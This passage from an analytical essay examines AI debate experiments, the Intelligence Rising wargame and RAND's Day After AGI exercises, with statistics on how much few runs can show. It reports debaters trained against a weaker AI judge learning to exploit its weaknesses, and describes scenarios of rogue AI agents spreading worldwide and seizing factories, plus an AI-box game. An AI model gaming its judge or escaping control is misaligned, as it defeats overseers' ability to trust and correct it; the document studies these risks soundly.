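Later experiments replaced the human debaters with AI systems, and some of the earlier results held up. In the 2023 study, the honest debater had failed to make the best use of the evidence in 46% of the debates that human judges got wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found a similar pattern in debates between language models. Most of the human judges' errors came from poor arguing by the debater with the correct answer, mainly a bad choice of quotations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of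 Controversial Claims* (2025), debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy for every type of judge.

By October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues could use a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, for the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total and asked about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. In the basic version, 41% of judges chose the correct statement before reading a debate and 58% did afterwards. Judges given a single consultant instead did not improve, with 51% correct before and 49% after.

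That agrees with the 2023 finding that an opponent helps human judges, but 58% is far below 84%. Claude had no hidden text to quote from, so judges could not rely on verified quotations, and many of them had a false belief to overcome. The lower figure therefore need not mean that Claude debated worse than the students. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no private source of information. The hidden story was a convenient way to represent an expert who knows more than the judge, but it probably made debate look more widely useful than it is.

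The all-human experiments could not show what happens when the judge is an AI. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most of the other settings with AI judges, there was no gain comparable to that of human judges.

A few months of student debates also could not reproduce the effect of training an AI on a very large number of debates. Carro and colleagues report that other researchers have now tried such training with a weaker AI as the judge. The training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Student debaters might have missed this kind of strategy, although an AI judge's weaknesses don't show that people would fall for the same arguments.

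## Who decides what happens next: Intelligence Rising

Somebody has to decide what the players' actions achieve, no matter how an exercise represents its AI. When the company in the password exercise restricts its agent, for example, the story can't continue until somebody decides whether the restriction worked. The designer's method for making these decisions affects how realistic the story is and whether runs can be compared.

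A fixed rule might be that a restriction stops the agent unless the agent holds passwords for more than one customer. Every facilitator would get the same result from the same moves, and a sceptic could check the ruling afterwards. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee each move. If the bank's director wants to cut the bank off from the internet and the rules don't cover it, the facilitator has to forbid the move or improvise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in the short decision games that use adjudication at all, the outcomes are generally predetermined, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure story.

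Dice add luck, which real crises also involve, and stop a facilitator from choosing a favourite ending. Somebody still has to set the odds, and a designer who wants to compare runs should record them along with the roll.

In a matrix game, a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it would work, the other players give reasons why it wouldn't, and the facilitator turns the balance of arguments into odds. Suppose an action succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, a 58% chance, and each unanswered argument moves the target by one. The red-team player gives three reasons why the agent can install itself at the bank: the passwords are valid, the agent already has permission to install software, and few staff are at work. The bank's director gives two reasons why it can't. One argument is left unanswered, so the target drops to 6 and the chance rises to 72%. If the director had said nothing,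 the chance would have been 92%. This method draws on everyone's knowledge and leaves a record of the reasoning, but it rewards players who argue well.

Expert judgement can deal with any move and take every detail into account, but it is the hardest method to repeat. In one of the early games run by Avin and colleagues, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, and the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Another facilitator could have reached a very different outcome with the same players, so the unemployment figure is less reliable than its precision suggests.

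### How a game works

Intelligence Rising combines fixed rules, dice and the facilitator's judgement. Its four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

Each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. A team may take two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, from a research treaty to a naval blockade. The limit forces a government to choose, for example, between dealing with disinformation and preparing for more dangerous AI. Teams also divide their research capacity among AI projects. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret, and the facilitator then tells only them the result. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes what has happened in the world.

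Research follows a technology chart with two lanes, one for language and world modelling and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the early 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it assigned to a project. New products can raise "concerns", the designers' word for harmful side effects that players may try to reduce. The fourth and highest level of the chart leads to *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

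Each team also has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to attack or defend computers). A team can win by safely developing transformative AI, or by keeping its budget or one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full turn. Under some conditions, all the teams lose.

A dice roll usually determines whether a deployed system is safe. If several teams deploy systems, each team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for the world.

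The facilitator has a lot of power within these rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a 12-player game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. That is plausible, but another expert might have ruled that China would avoid a war that could wreck the factories. Either ruling would have changed what the players had to worry about for the rest of the game.

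### What the facilitators reported

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had all helped design the game, facilitated them. The three had to rule on invasions and treaties, but their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, not international relations. They wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated, and the four acknowledge that the breadth of the subject makes it hard to rule on the spot, and that people who both design and run a game push its story in particular directions.

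Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38. Thirteen of these were for university courses or student groups, seven for think tanks or other non-profits, six for training courses, four for AI companies, two for insurers, and the rest for academic and other groups. Outside the conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players. Groups found the game by word of mouth, which helps explain why so many players came from AI-risk circles.

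The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form covered the main events and ratings of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games to refresh their memory. Each then listed answers to three questions about lessons and recurring behaviour, and together the three of them sorted the answers into groups. The findings are therefore mostly that something happened "often" or "in most games", without a count. The facilitators had also swapped lessons throughout those years, so their accounts were not independent.

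In Intelligence Rising, technology companies almost always competed to advance as fast as possible when research was public. In most games, states raced by funding their companies or buying their services, and in a large minority they competed directly. More than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

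In the few games where teams agreed to slow down AI development or pursue it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared, and some were still trying to counter disinformation when companies were close to the most advanced technologies on the game's chart.

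To interpret these patterns, an observer needs to know which ones the rules produced. The facilitators report that complete nationalisation of AI companies was acceptable in China but not in the West. However, they created much of that difference themselves by requiring extra checks when an American team tried it, to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. By contrast, the people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often spent most of their turns together at one table, though nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. That behaviour came from the players and shows how they pictured relations between Chinese companies and the state.

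Governments fall behind in these games partly because of the design and partly because of the players' choices. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Players on government teams could have acted early, but in most games they failed to keep up.

Prospects were best when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed treaties with rigorous verification. Military conflict never improved an ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave everyone a reason to hurry. Building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, and the facilitators suggest this may be because teams could build cyber power in secret.

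The games are weak evidence for this advice, though it may be sound. Facilitators made cheating harder the more effort teams had put into verification, so verification worked partly because the facilitators believed it would. Even after a treaty that nobody broke, the ending typically depended on a die roll. The players themselves provided better evidence by seldom reaching such a treaty.

### Why did nobody wait?

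In almost all the games, the facilitator offered teams the option to delay deploying radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Some teams had earlier agreed to slow their research, so this finding is about the final decision, when a team could deploy the system and had reason to think it might be unsafe.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project validated growing alarm that runaway competition would drive the reckless adoption of unsafe technologies. Whether the project does validate that alarm depends on why the teams went ahead with those technologies.

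The victory conditions gave players a strong reason to deploy. As an invented example, suppose two companies can deploy on the final turn, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. If both deploy, the chance of a good ending is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If only one deploys, the chance is 70%. A player who cared only about how the world ended up would therefore hold back even if the rival made no promise to do the same. But that player would give up the chance to win by developing the technology, and might hand the victory to the rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum.

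The fixed ending adds to the pressure. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, so they averaged less than five hours each. A team that reaches radically transformative AI on the last turn has no later turn in which to finish its safety research, so it must deploy immediately or not at all. A real company could spend three more months on that research and still release its system. The facilitators also say that negotiations in the closing minutes usually failed to satisfy both states, which is unsurprising given how little time the players had to agree on control of a new technology.

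Players' own beliefs could have made them more or less likely to deploy. Many knew about AI risks and took them seriously, which might have made them unusually willing to wait. If even they deployed, less worried people might too. But someone who thinks AI companies are reckless may play a reckless chief executive for that reason, and their choices would then reflect what they already believed about companies. Players may also have wanted to see how the story ended, like the curious gatekeepers in the AI-box game.

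Much also depends on how the facilitator presented the choice. Players who hear "Your safety team asks for six more months" have a respectable reason to wait, while "Do you want to roll?" encourages them to gamble. Facilitators also differed in how they determined whether an advanced system was safe, so a delay may have seemed more useful in some games than in others.

Faulty recollection is a less likely explanation. A company that refused to deploy at the last moment would have been memorable, and it is hard to believe that all three facilitators forgot one. They could more easily have overlooked a partial delay, such as a company that spent an extra turn on safety research and then deployed, because they may have remembered it as ordinary development. With forms for 17 games, an outsider also cannot check how often the facilitator offered the choice, or in what words.

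The victory conditions and the abrupt ending were probably the main causes of this result. It occurred in every game, which suggests a cause that was always present. The players ranged from students to employees of AI companies, and three people narrated the games in somewhat different ways, but the core rules stayed the same. However, the players' shared interest in AI risk was nearly as constant, so the existing games can't rule it out as a cause.

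The finding supports the claim that people who know an AI system may be catastrophically unsafe can still choose to deploy it when the rules reward them for winning. It gives little reason to conclude that a real company would never wait, however strong the statistical evidence from 43 games without a delay.

### A version that could separate the causes

A designer could learn more by varying the suspected causes one at a time. *Wargaming AGI Development* describes military games that do this, with one group playing a baseline game using current capabilities and another using new ones.

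For Intelligence Rising, the easiest approach would be to start near the end of the game. Every group would read the same one-page history, in which two rival companies can deploy radically transformative AI this turn. Each company's safety team puts the chance that its system is safe at 70% and expects another turn of research to raise it to 90%. The designer would then vary only three things.

| Suspected cause | Half of the groups | The other half | Evidence that it matters |
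|---|---|---|---|
| Victory conditions | A company wins by safely deploying its own system | All teams win if the world ends up safe, whoever deploys | More delays in the second half |
| The short game | This is the last turn | Two more turns will follow | More delays in the second half |
| Narration | The facilitator presents the choice freely | The facilitator reads out a neutral text | A different rate of delay, in either direction |

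Combining the three changes gives eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). With ten groups assigned at random to each version, there would be 80 runs, and every comparison in the table would use all 80, with 40 on each side. At an hour per run, the experiment would take 80 hours, less than half the time the original games took.

The designer can't randomly assign a player's background, but could recruit two kinds of players, such as people from AI-risk conferences and product managers from technology companies, and spread each kind evenly over the eight versions. If the product managers waited more often under identical rules, the choice of players would partly explain the lack of delays in the original games.

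If each company team wrote down its decision and its reasons before anyone rolled a die, no one would have to rely on memory. Someone who didn't know which version the team had played could then sort the reasons. "We would have lost" would suggest that the victory conditions influenced the decision, while "a real company would never wait" would show that the team was portraying what it already believed.

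If the teams still deployed in all eight versions, the original finding would be much harder to dismiss as a product of the rules. If they mostly waited once everyone could win together, the finding would reflect the scoring. A frozen endgame leaves out the grudges and trust that teams build over several hours, so the designer should also run some full-length games to see whether that history changes the decision.

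### Tsunami, a game about governments

Another way to test a finding is to see whether a different team's game produces it. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a related game about how developing and deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change relations between states. RAND defines AGI as AI that equals humans in most or all domains, whereas the designers of Intelligence Rising define radically transformative AI by how much it changes society. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence started the project on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

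Both games treat the rivalry between states as central and explore how leaders might decide under great uncertainty. Both teams also report lessons about their own games, and RAND includes lessons about game design among its results. But both teams assumed from the start that very advanced AI may arrive and upset the balance of power between countries, so their agreement on that point is not evidence that it will.

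Tsunami and Intelligence Rising differ most in whose decisions they study. Tsunami is about national leaders who have to bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. In Intelligence Rising, companies have full teams of their own, and these teams often decide whether to deploy. Tsunami also covers what a country does with AGI after it arrives, which Intelligence Rising mostly leaves to a die roll and the facilitator's closing narration.

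Tsunami is therefore a poor test of the finding that no team delayed deployment, because a president who holds back a national programme faces different pressures from a chief executive with investors and a competitor. Tsunami is better suited to checking the claim that governments react too late. In Intelligence Rising, the designers made companies outpace governments that did nothing, and each government had only two policy actions a turn. If leaders also put off preparing in a game without those two features, the delay would be more likely to come from how people play governments. RAND wants Tsunami only to "begin illuminating" the dynamics behind AGI's effect on geopolitics.

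## From discussion to findings: RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Alongside Tsunami, RAND runs a much larger series of AI exercises that need almost no rulings, because RAND writes the scenario in advance and the players only recommend what the US government should do. RAND's analysts then turn the players' discussion into published findings, so much of what readers learn from the reports depends on choices the analysts make after the exercise ends.

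### The Day After method

The method is more than thirty years old. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes exercises for the US Air Force in which teams read that someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or another country, and then had to propose a response. Seeing the aftermath of a disaster should help people think about what to do before one happens.

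RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied the method to attacks through computer networks, with senior security officials and people from the telecommunications and computing industries as players. RAND's early work on the subject produced a set of proposals for making such a crisis less likely or less damaging. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace* presents these proposals as a reflection of how serious the threat looked to the players, who also did not want to overreact to a largely hypothetical problem.

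Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the Day After exercises for artificial general intelligence. Ten to 16 participants spend two hours on a crisis that develops over two turns. In many of the exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting.

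An expert briefs the players at the start of each turn and answers their questions. The players' imaginary staffs present several courses of action, and the facilitator leads a discussion of goals, options and consequences. The role-play is light. The player acting as treasury secretary represents the department's interests but may depart from them, and need not imitate a real one. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some runs, the players also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

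Players need no preparation, so an exercise is easy to repeat with different groups. RAND wanted a variety of groups because nobody knows which agencies or industries an AI crisis would affect most.

### Four runs of the Robot Insurgency

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has affected self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss who did it, how to respond, and how to prevent another attack.

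In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with small changes to the scenario and the courses of action along the way. The four groups were very different:

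| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had a government background, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The officials included former deputy secretaries, who had helped make decisions of this kind. But RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI, then widened the search to other security agencies, people the invitees recommended, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A real committee would probably include more people who had given AI little thought.

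### How a conversation becomes a list

A dedicated notetaker records each discussion under three headings. *Key issues* are the judgements on which the players' decisions depend, such as who launched the attack. *Capabilities* are things players want the government to be able to do, such as shutting down one type of robot without shutting down all of them. *Playbooks* are response plans written in advance. Analysts who watched the exercises then look for common themes in the notes from all the runs. From the four runs, they listed seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

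That is 19 items from a two-hour exercise, or about six minutes each even if a group spent the whole time in discussion and covered every item. Many items overlap, so players could discuss several at once, but they can't have examined any very closely.

The notetakers also record needs that nobody states outright. Players said, for example, that it would be useful to capture and study copies of the rogue AI. Smith and colleagues write that this implied a need for the technical ability to do so quickly. That inference is reasonable, but it means the recorded need came partly from the analysts.

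An analyst using RAND's headings might summarize the two remarks from the password exercise's debrief as a need for "rapid information-sharing between companies and government". That is fair, but it leaves out what each person needed. The chief executive only needed to know whom to call, and the duty officer needed a list of customers. A reader of the summary might imagine a new government office, when the agency could probably arrange both things within a week.

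A list like this also leaves out who asked for each thing. When players disagreed, the dispute often became a key issue, but the reader can't tell which side the former principals took and which the junior analysts did. In two of the runs, for example, players argued about whether to encourage civilians to destroy possibly dangerous machines. Some thought the threat called for something like civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Readers might give the second view more weight if it came from someone who had managed a national emergency.

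Smith and colleagues also don't report how many players agreed. They often write that participants "in all exercises" wanted something, which could mean all 50 players or just one in each run. They do give a rough idea of how widely some needs came up: all four groups wanted backups for critical infrastructure, two groups discussed plans for talking to the public, and one pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to coordinate a response.

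Even this information can disappear in a summary. In the body of the report, the players who made the point about compromised networks, and therefore called for secure communications, all came from one run. In the key takeaways at the front, "many participants" say the country would need secure communications and backup systems. Both passages can be true, since many people may have wanted the backups. But someone who reads only the takeaways will probably think secure communications had much wider support than the body describes.

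The list also omits what the facilitator asked just before a player spoke. If the duty officer brings up the customer list himself, he has noticed a gap, but if he says yes when the facilitator asks, "Would a list have helped?", he may only be agreeing with a sensible suggestion. RAND's three headings have a similar effect on a larger scale because they prompt players to say what is missing. If a player says the existing emergency plans would work, that is important but doesn't fit easily under any of the headings.

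Researchers who analyse interviews can check their judgement by *coding* the record. They define each category in writing, have two people separately sort every remark into the categories, and then compare the results, allowing for agreement by chance. Suppose two analysts agree on 80 of 100 remarks when deciding which are requests for a new capability. If each marked half the remarks as requests, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so they achieved 30 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance. This gives a score of 0.6 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if each marked only ten remarks as requests, they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so agreeing on 80 would be no better than guessing.

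Smith and colleagues describe the analysts' review of the notes but no check of this kind. RAND has since adopted a standard template for notes, which should make runs easier to compare. For RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, an internal AI tool combined the notes from 26 games, and people then reviewed the findings for accuracy and completeness. A tool like this can apply the same definitions to every game. But it may leave out a good idea that only one player had, and a reviewer will notice the omission only by going back to the notes. Neither the template nor the tool can recover a remark that the notetaker never wrote down. Recording the games would solve that problem, though some officials might then say less.

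### Whom the players blamed

The main finding of the Robot Insurgency exercise is that players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. All four groups therefore discussed who was responsible, and players in each suggested that the government invest in ways to find out faster.

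The scenario made part of this result almost inevitable. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked the players to consider who it was, so they naturally wanted to know.

The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative. The players identified some "no-regret" measures that a government can take without knowing who attacked it, such as strengthening the defences of power stations and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they could not find one response that suited every attacker. This is a claim about what is possible, and readers can check the reasoning without trusting the players' authority or knowing how many of them agreed.

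The finding is weaker as evidence of how officials would behave. In the second turn of every run, RAND told the players that the AI was responsible, so they could only say what they would do if it had been China. To observe a decision, RAND could tell half the groups in the second turn that China was responsible and the other half that an AI was. It could also leave the question open and vary how confident the intelligence services are that China was responsible, to see how much doubt players accept before they recommend a military response.

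Booth and Reddie (2026) take that more experimental approach in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, using a game called Tantalus that they designed to study threats in cyberspace. In real life, researchers rarely see a government prepare an attack, receive a threat and change its mind, but a game can record all three steps. The data are the players' actions, so the results depend less on how a notetaker summarises a discussion. However, players can only do what the rules allow, so they are unlikely to raise questions such as whether civilians should destroy their neighbours' robots.

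### What recurs across the series

Other scenarios in the series have produced a similar pattern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This finding is more useful than a list of needs because it connects players' beliefs to their recommendations.

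*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which a virus designed with AI is accidentally released. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of another RAND scenario, in which China's new cyber AI begins to close off American access to Chinese networks and a wave of attacks then hits the United States and Taiwan. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it.

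| Scenario | Runs | Questions that divided the players or that they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Would the first country to build AGI gain a lasting advantage, and how dangerous is AGI to everyone? |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Who or what launched the attack? |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Did China launch the attacks, had its AI escaped control, or was somebody else responsible? |
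| Viral Uplift | 10 | Does AI merely add to biological threats or transform them, and should governments restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them? |

RAND has also published reports that combine many games. Its 2026 synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games in five scenarios, played between June 2025 and February 2026. The economic report also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held or set in Europe. Adding these totals would probably count some games twice, because the loss-of-control and economic reports both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society and their dates overlap. The loss-of-control report also includes a scenario about European energy.

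In the economic games, players repeatedly warned that AI could put people out of work faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about AI and the crisis ends in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's advisers, and again struggled to decide who was responsible in time to act.

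Two needs recur in very different scenarios. The first is for the government to understand advanced AI without depending on what companies tell it, which came up when players faced rogue agents, a Chinese AI programme and mass unemployment. The second is to have response plans in place before the crisis begins.

The repetition is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. The same organisation designed the scenarios, asked about the same three things and often recruited similar people. It also wrote several scenarios to make the attacker's identity unclear, so it is unsurprising that players kept asking for faster attribution. Evidence of a need is stronger when players raise it in a scenario that does little to suggest it. Players dealing with mass unemployment could easily have talked only about benefits and taxes, so the plot is less likely to explain their interest in whether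 the government can evaluate AI systems for itself.

RAND's researchers also held some of these views before the exercises began. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a paper in February 2025 about the national security problems that AGI would pose. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre describes one trade-off, which is that a national programme to build AGI first might provoke a race with China, while a moratorium might let China get ahead. Players in Two Moonshots, which Predd helped to write up, divided over much the same choice. They may have divided because the choice is real, but the exercise was not an independent discovery of it.

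### Three readings of a stated need

Suppose the players say the government needs a back channel to China, a private line for discussing a rogue AI before and during a crisis. A reader could take this as a record of what these players thought, as evidence that officials in such a crisis would want a back channel, or as evidence that a back channel would help.

| What a reader might conclude | What would support it | What the Robot Insurgency provides |
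|---|---|---|
| These players thought a back channel would be useful | An accurate record of the discussion | Good support, but no count of how many agreed |
| Officials in such a crisis would want one | Requests from people like those officials, without prompting | Some support, mainly from the run with officials only |
| A back channel would help | Evidence that China would answer, believe the warning and act on it | None, because nobody played China |

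The method supports the first conclusion well. Smith and colleagues say they wanted to know what capabilities players *believe* they need, and that their list contains only what came up in the exercises.

Support for the second conclusion varies from item to item. All four groups considered cooperation with China vital once they knew about the rogue AI. Since one group consisted entirely of current and former officials and another almost entirely of analysts, the view doesn't seem to depend on whether a person has worked in government. For needs that came up in only two runs, it matters a great deal which two, and the report doesn't identify them.

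Players also give up nothing when they ask for something in an exercise, so these requests have the same weakness as imaginary purchases. In government, a minister who wants backup systems for hospitals has to take the money from something else. RAND could make the requests more realistic by giving each player 100 points at the end to divide privately among the seven capabilities. The points would not be real money, but players would have to give less to one capability to give more to another. This would take about five minutes and show how many players wanted each capability and whether officials and analysts had different priorities.

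The third conclusion needs evidence from outside the exercise. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics. Nobody ruled on whether any of these would work. An engineer would have to assess whether isolating one data centre helps when the AI has already copied itself elsewhere, and how many hospitals the pulse would shut down.

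RAND's summaries sometimes blur this distinction. RAND says players in the Societal Warfare games "found" that hostile messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI firms. The players may well be right, but they were role-playing presidential advisers, so the game shows only that they believed this. A survey or an experiment with real messages could test the claim.

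The same summary first describes recommendations that players felt would be needed, then lists the report's own recommendations. RAND's researchers know far more about security policy than most people, but their recommendations need support from their other knowledge as well as from the games. For example, RAND's economic report warns that income tax revenue would fall if AI increased output while fewer people worked. Tax records and economic models can test that claim, and another 26 games would add little evidence.

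### Preparation without prediction

Rich Girven, who works on RAND's Day After AGI series, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects could be so large and uncertain that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy beforehand. They expect policy to develop through crises. Officials can still prepare by working out what they would need to know and do. An exercise helps when researchers do not yet know which parts of a problem matter.

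The exercises are worth holding because they can reveal gaps in preparation even if the scenario never happens, as a fire drill can reveal a locked exit. In the Robot Insurgency, players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to disconnect it safely, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. Someone can now ask the responsible agencies whether a better list exists and who has the authority to order a shutdown, and the answers would also be useful in an ordinary cyberattack.

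The argument doesn't settle how much to spend on each capability. A government that can afford backup systems for hospitals or a laboratory for analysing rogue AI, but not both, has to estimate how likely each kind of crisis is and how much each investment would help. Those estimates are predictions, even if the exercise that led to the suggested investments involved none. Mitre argues that AGI is plausible and its consequences would be so serious that it is prudent to think it through. That justifies some preparation, but it doesn't establish which investment to make first.

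Girven makes a larger claim, calling the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. By the time he wrote, RAND had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. This is an unusually large body of discussion about events that have not happened, but outsiders mostly receive lists of issues and needs, so they can't study the hesitations and disagreements that Girven considers part of the data. Publishing anonymised notes, with each remark labelled by run and type of player, would let other researchers check the lists and ask their own questions.

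Smith and colleagues plan to run the Robot Insurgency again with some of the requested capabilities already available. In one version, players could quickly analyse the attack and identify its source. In others, they might criticise a response plan written by RAND. These runs could show whether players use what earlier groups asked for and whether it changes their recommendations. But if the fictional attribution tool is always right, it will almost certainly look useful. RAND could learn more if, in some runs, the tool attributed the attack to China with 80% confidence when the real attacker was an AI. RAND could then see whether players consider other possible attackers.

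## How many runs are needed, and for which claim

All four groups that played the Robot Insurgency wanted to attack the rogue AI, but RAND might have missed groups that would not. How much four runs can support depends on the claim, and a reader can calculate it for a claim about frequency.

### What a few runs can rule out

Suppose a proportion *p* of all the groups RAND might have recruited would want to attack. The chance that all four recruited groups would want to is *p*⁴, which is about 5% if *p* is 47% and smaller if *p* is lower. Statisticians usually rule out values that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so a result of four out of four rules out rates below about 47% (the one-sided 95% lower bound, 0.05^(1/4)). RAND's unanimous result is therefore compatible with a true rate of only about half.

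For *n* runs, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*) if something happened every time. If it never happened, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs | If it happened every time, the rate is at least | If it never happened, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 43 | 93% | 7% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

One run can show that an outcome is possible, but the designer may need many runs to see it happen. If companies conceal an incident in one run out of 20 on average, four runs have only a 19% chance of including an example (1 − 0.95⁴), and the designer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. A short series without a disaster is therefore poor evidence that disasters are rare.

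The facilitators of Intelligence Rising recalled no team that delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. If all 43 games count as independent runs, the upper bound on the rate of such delays is 6.7%. But the same three people facilitated the games, and many players came from the same circles. If the 43 games contain only as much information as 20 independent ones, the bound rises to about 14%.

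Yudkowsky's record of three releases in five runs of the AI-box game is even less informative about how often release happens. The exact 95% confidence interval for the release rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Three or more releases would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 15%, and three or fewer would be very unlikely if it were above 95%.

All these bounds account only for chance. They assume that the players are a random sample of the people the claim is about, and none of these exercises had such a sample. Yudkowsky chose opponents who were sure they could not lose, and only 17 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players had worked in government. The 47% therefore applies to groups like RAND's, playing RAND's scenario with RAND's facilitator. More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting any of this. An essay in War on the Rocks about games between language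 models compares the problem to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. The comparison also fits a long series of human games with the same designers and the same kind of player.

### Why ten players are not ten runs

Players in the same run hear the same arguments and react to each other, so the several hundred players in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising are not several hundred separate pieces of evidence. In the password exercise, the chief executive and the head of security both kept quiet for six hours because of a single decision. If the die roll had kept the agent from spreading, all five players would have had a different second turn.

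Statisticians measure this overlap with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if players in the same run are no more alike than players in different runs, and 1 if everyone in a run gives the same answer. With *m* players in each run, the *design effect* is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of players by it gives the number of independent players who would provide the same information. Take 43 runs of ten players, with ρ = 0.5 as an illustration. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 430 players count as about 78. If ρ were 1, they would count as 43, one for each run.

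Adding players to each run therefore helps much less than adding runs. Putting 20 people in each of the 43 runs would double the number of players but raise the effective number from 78 to only 82. Holding 86 runs of ten people would raise it to 156.

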